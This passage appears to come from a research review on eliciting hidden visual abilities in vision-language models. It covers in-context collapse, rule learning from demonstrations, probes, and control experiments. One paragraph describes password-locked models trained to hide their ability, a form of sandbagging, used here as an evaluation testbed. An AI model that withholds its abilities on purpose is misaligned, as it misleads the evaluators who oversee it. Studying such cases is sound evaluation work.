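Adding demonstrations can also make a model much worse at a task it could already do. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports that Qwen2-VL-2B sorted small photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy without demonstrations, but with only 38% after 64 correctly labelled ones. A smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, fell from 72% to below the 25% expected from guessing. The answers were still valid category names, so a format error can't explain the drop.

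Rostami suggests detecting such failures by their copy rate, the share of queries on which the model's answer is the same as the label of the last demonstration:

$$\hat{r}(K) = P(\hat{y}_q = y_K).$$

Here $K$ is the number of demonstrations, $\hat{y}_q$ is the model's answer and $y_K$ is the last label. An evaluator can compute this rate without knowing the correct answers. With four equally common categories, a perfect model would match the last label 25% of the time by coincidence, so only a higher rate suggests copying.

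Wang and colleagues report similar failures, though their conclusions emphasise the gains. Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy at counting circles fell from 95.0% without demonstrations to 23.3% with 16. Qwen3-VL 4B, which is the same size, fell only from 88.1% to 82.1%, and the larger Qwen3.5 27B hardly changed. Rostami argues that how developers train a model to combine images and text matters more than its size, and reports a collapse even in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model. The Qwen results suggest that both training and size matter. Wang and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may be one cause of the failures, since 16 or 32 demonstrations with images can exceed 100,000 tokens.

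A collapse means that failure with demonstrations is no better evidence of a missing ability than failure without them. It also means that a search should include the zero-shot prompt as a candidate.

### Learning a rule from the prompt

Some tasks have no correct answer until the demonstrations supply a rule. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) showed models a group of objects in which one had an unusual colour and another an unusual shape. Only the demonstrations, not the question, specified which of the two to report.

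Every problem has two versions, one with pictures and one that describes the same objects in words. The table gives accuracy with no demonstrations and with four.

| Model | Words, none | Words, four | Pictures, none | Pictures, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

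As Wang and Li emphasise, demonstrations with pictures worked less well than demonstrations in words for all four models, but the pictures still raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. Scores near 50% without demonstrations are what a model would get if it always found both odd objects and reported one at random. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which one to report, which is not a new visual skill and could have been explained in a single sentence.

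Wang and Li also traced how the rule moves through the network. In the middle layers, each demonstration's answer attends to the correct object in its own picture, even when the model answers the query wrongly. The final position in the prompt, from which the model generates its answer, attends to the demonstrations only in later layers, where the link between answer and object is less clear. Wang and Li conclude that models often infer the rule but fail to apply it.

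Wang and Li's interventions give this account only limited support. Forcing the models to spread their attention evenly over the image tokens lowered accuracy in three of four models to 45–52%, roughly the level without demonstrations. But this may also have disrupted how the models process the query, and the fourth model scored zero, which suggests that the intervention broke it. When Wang and Li instead strengthened the supposedly missing link, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points on any of four tasks, so either the repair is crude or the missing link isn't the main problem.

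A cleaner test of learning uses labels that the model can't have seen before. Rostami replaced the names of image categories with invented words such as "blorp". Without demonstrations, a model can only guess which word goes with which category, so accuracy above chance has to come from the prompt. Rostami found that with the normal names, some models stayed accurate as demonstrations were added, but these models couldn't learn the invented names, so a model can keep a stable score without using its demonstrations.

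A model that learns from a prompt to call cats "blorp" could probably already tell cats from other animals. Most of the evidence that demonstrations teach vision-language models concerns new names and new rules for reporting what they see. None of these studies shows that a few demonstrations can give a model a new perceptual skill, and the attempt to do so with high counts failed.

### Probes, locked models and fine-tuning

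Researchers can also look for an ability without relying on prompts. Wang and colleagues cite *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that vision-language models can contain useful visual information that they don't use in their answers. Researchers often look for such information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the number of legs, from the model's internal activations.

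A successful probe shows that the information is present, so the image-processing part of the model did not lose it. But researchers train probes on correct answers, so the probe may supply part of the skill. The model may also represent the legs but have no way to turn that information into an answer. Probes are therefore more useful for explaining why a prompt worked than for showing that some prompt would work.

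Changing activations directly gives stronger evidence of an ability, because the network itself then has to produce the result. Park and colleagues obtained their small blue circles this way, and the generator could not have copied one because the training data had none. Copying is harder to rule out in a large vision-language model, because nobody can list everything in its training data.

Greenblatt and colleagues created models whose hidden abilities were known in advance. They trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The password brought the full ability back, which showed that the model still had it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the ability without the password.

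In that experiment, however, fine-tuning on the demonstrations changed the models' weights. Prompting doesn't do this, so the result doesn't show that a search over prompts would have found the ability. Fine-tuning can also teach new skills, which again raises the question of whether the demonstrations taught the ability. Two findings suggest that they released an existing ability instead. The models needed only a few examples, and training on one task could also unlock others, even behind different passwords, although examples from one task would rarely teach a model to do another.

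Rostami's proposed remedy for collapse shows how hard it can be to tell whether a method reveals an ability or supplies one. He added a small set of trainable weights to the part of the network that combines images and text, and trained them on one artificial task with invented labels. In one test with sixteen demonstrations, this raised accuracy on invented labels from 39% to 91%. Adding the same number of weights to the late layers did not help. The improvement carried over to photographs and clothing images that weren't part of the training, so the new weights hadn't just memorised one task. But the original model couldn't do this with the prompts he tried, so an evaluator of that model shouldn't credit it with the improved score.

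Researchers could run a good test of demonstration search on a locked vision-language model, trained to miscount legs unless the prompt contains a password. They would check whether the search finds demonstrations that restore correct counting. A failure would reveal a weakness in the search, because the model would certainly be able to count correctly.

### Testing a found prompt

An evaluator with a promising demonstration set can tell the three explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. Each row of the table lists one change and what its result would suggest.

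| Change | If the gain remains | If the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations | format, topic or the range of answers was enough | the model used the link between pictures and answers |
| Blank out the demonstration images | the text was enough | the model used the demonstration pictures |
| Blank out the query image | the answer came from the prompt or from habit | the model used the query picture |
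| Use unseen queries | the effect is general | luck, near-copies or a narrow shortcut |
| Use a model known to lack the ability | the prompt teaches or offers a shortcut | the original model contributed an ability of its own |

Swapping the answers of two demonstrations changes nothing if the answers are the same, so for short prompts it is better to draw wrong answers from elsewhere in the candidate pool. With sixteen demonstrations and five possible answers, about a fifth of the shuffled answers will still be correct by chance. The size of the drop after shuffling also doesn't show whether a model has a hidden ability. On simple pictures, 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers lowered Qwen3-VL 235B's score from 81.1% to 57.5% but hardly changed the 2-billion-parameter version's. This suggests that the larger model relies on its demonstrations and the smaller one makes little use of them.

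Unseen queries must use pictures that did not appear, even in altered form, in the data used to find the prompt. In the colour task of Wang and colleagues, one photograph of a tiger could have five recoloured versions. The evaluator should keep all versions of a picture on the same side of the split and test some animals that appear in no demonstration. A second set of queries could require the same skill in another setting, such as counting the legs of chairs. If the prompt raises accuracy there too, the gain is unlikely to come from a shortcut tied to animal pictures.

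The hardest control to arrange is a model known to lack the ability. In the password experiments, the weaker model that the locked one imitates would work. For vision-language models, an easier substitute is to give the same model a blank query image, since it can't count legs it can't see. A stricter test repeats the whole search on the control, because the search adapts its prompts to the model. If the search finds prompts that raise the score by 15 points even when the model can't see the query image, it is good at finding shortcuts.

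The evaluator can then compare the two gains:

$$(a_1 - a_0) - (c_1 - c_0),$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the tested model's accuracies before and after the search, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are those of the control. If the tested model gains 20 points and the control 15, only 5 points are left as evidence of an existing ability. With 400 separate queries for each of the four scores and accuracies near 50%, the standard error of this difference is also 5 points. Reducing it to 2.5 would take 1,600 queries per score.
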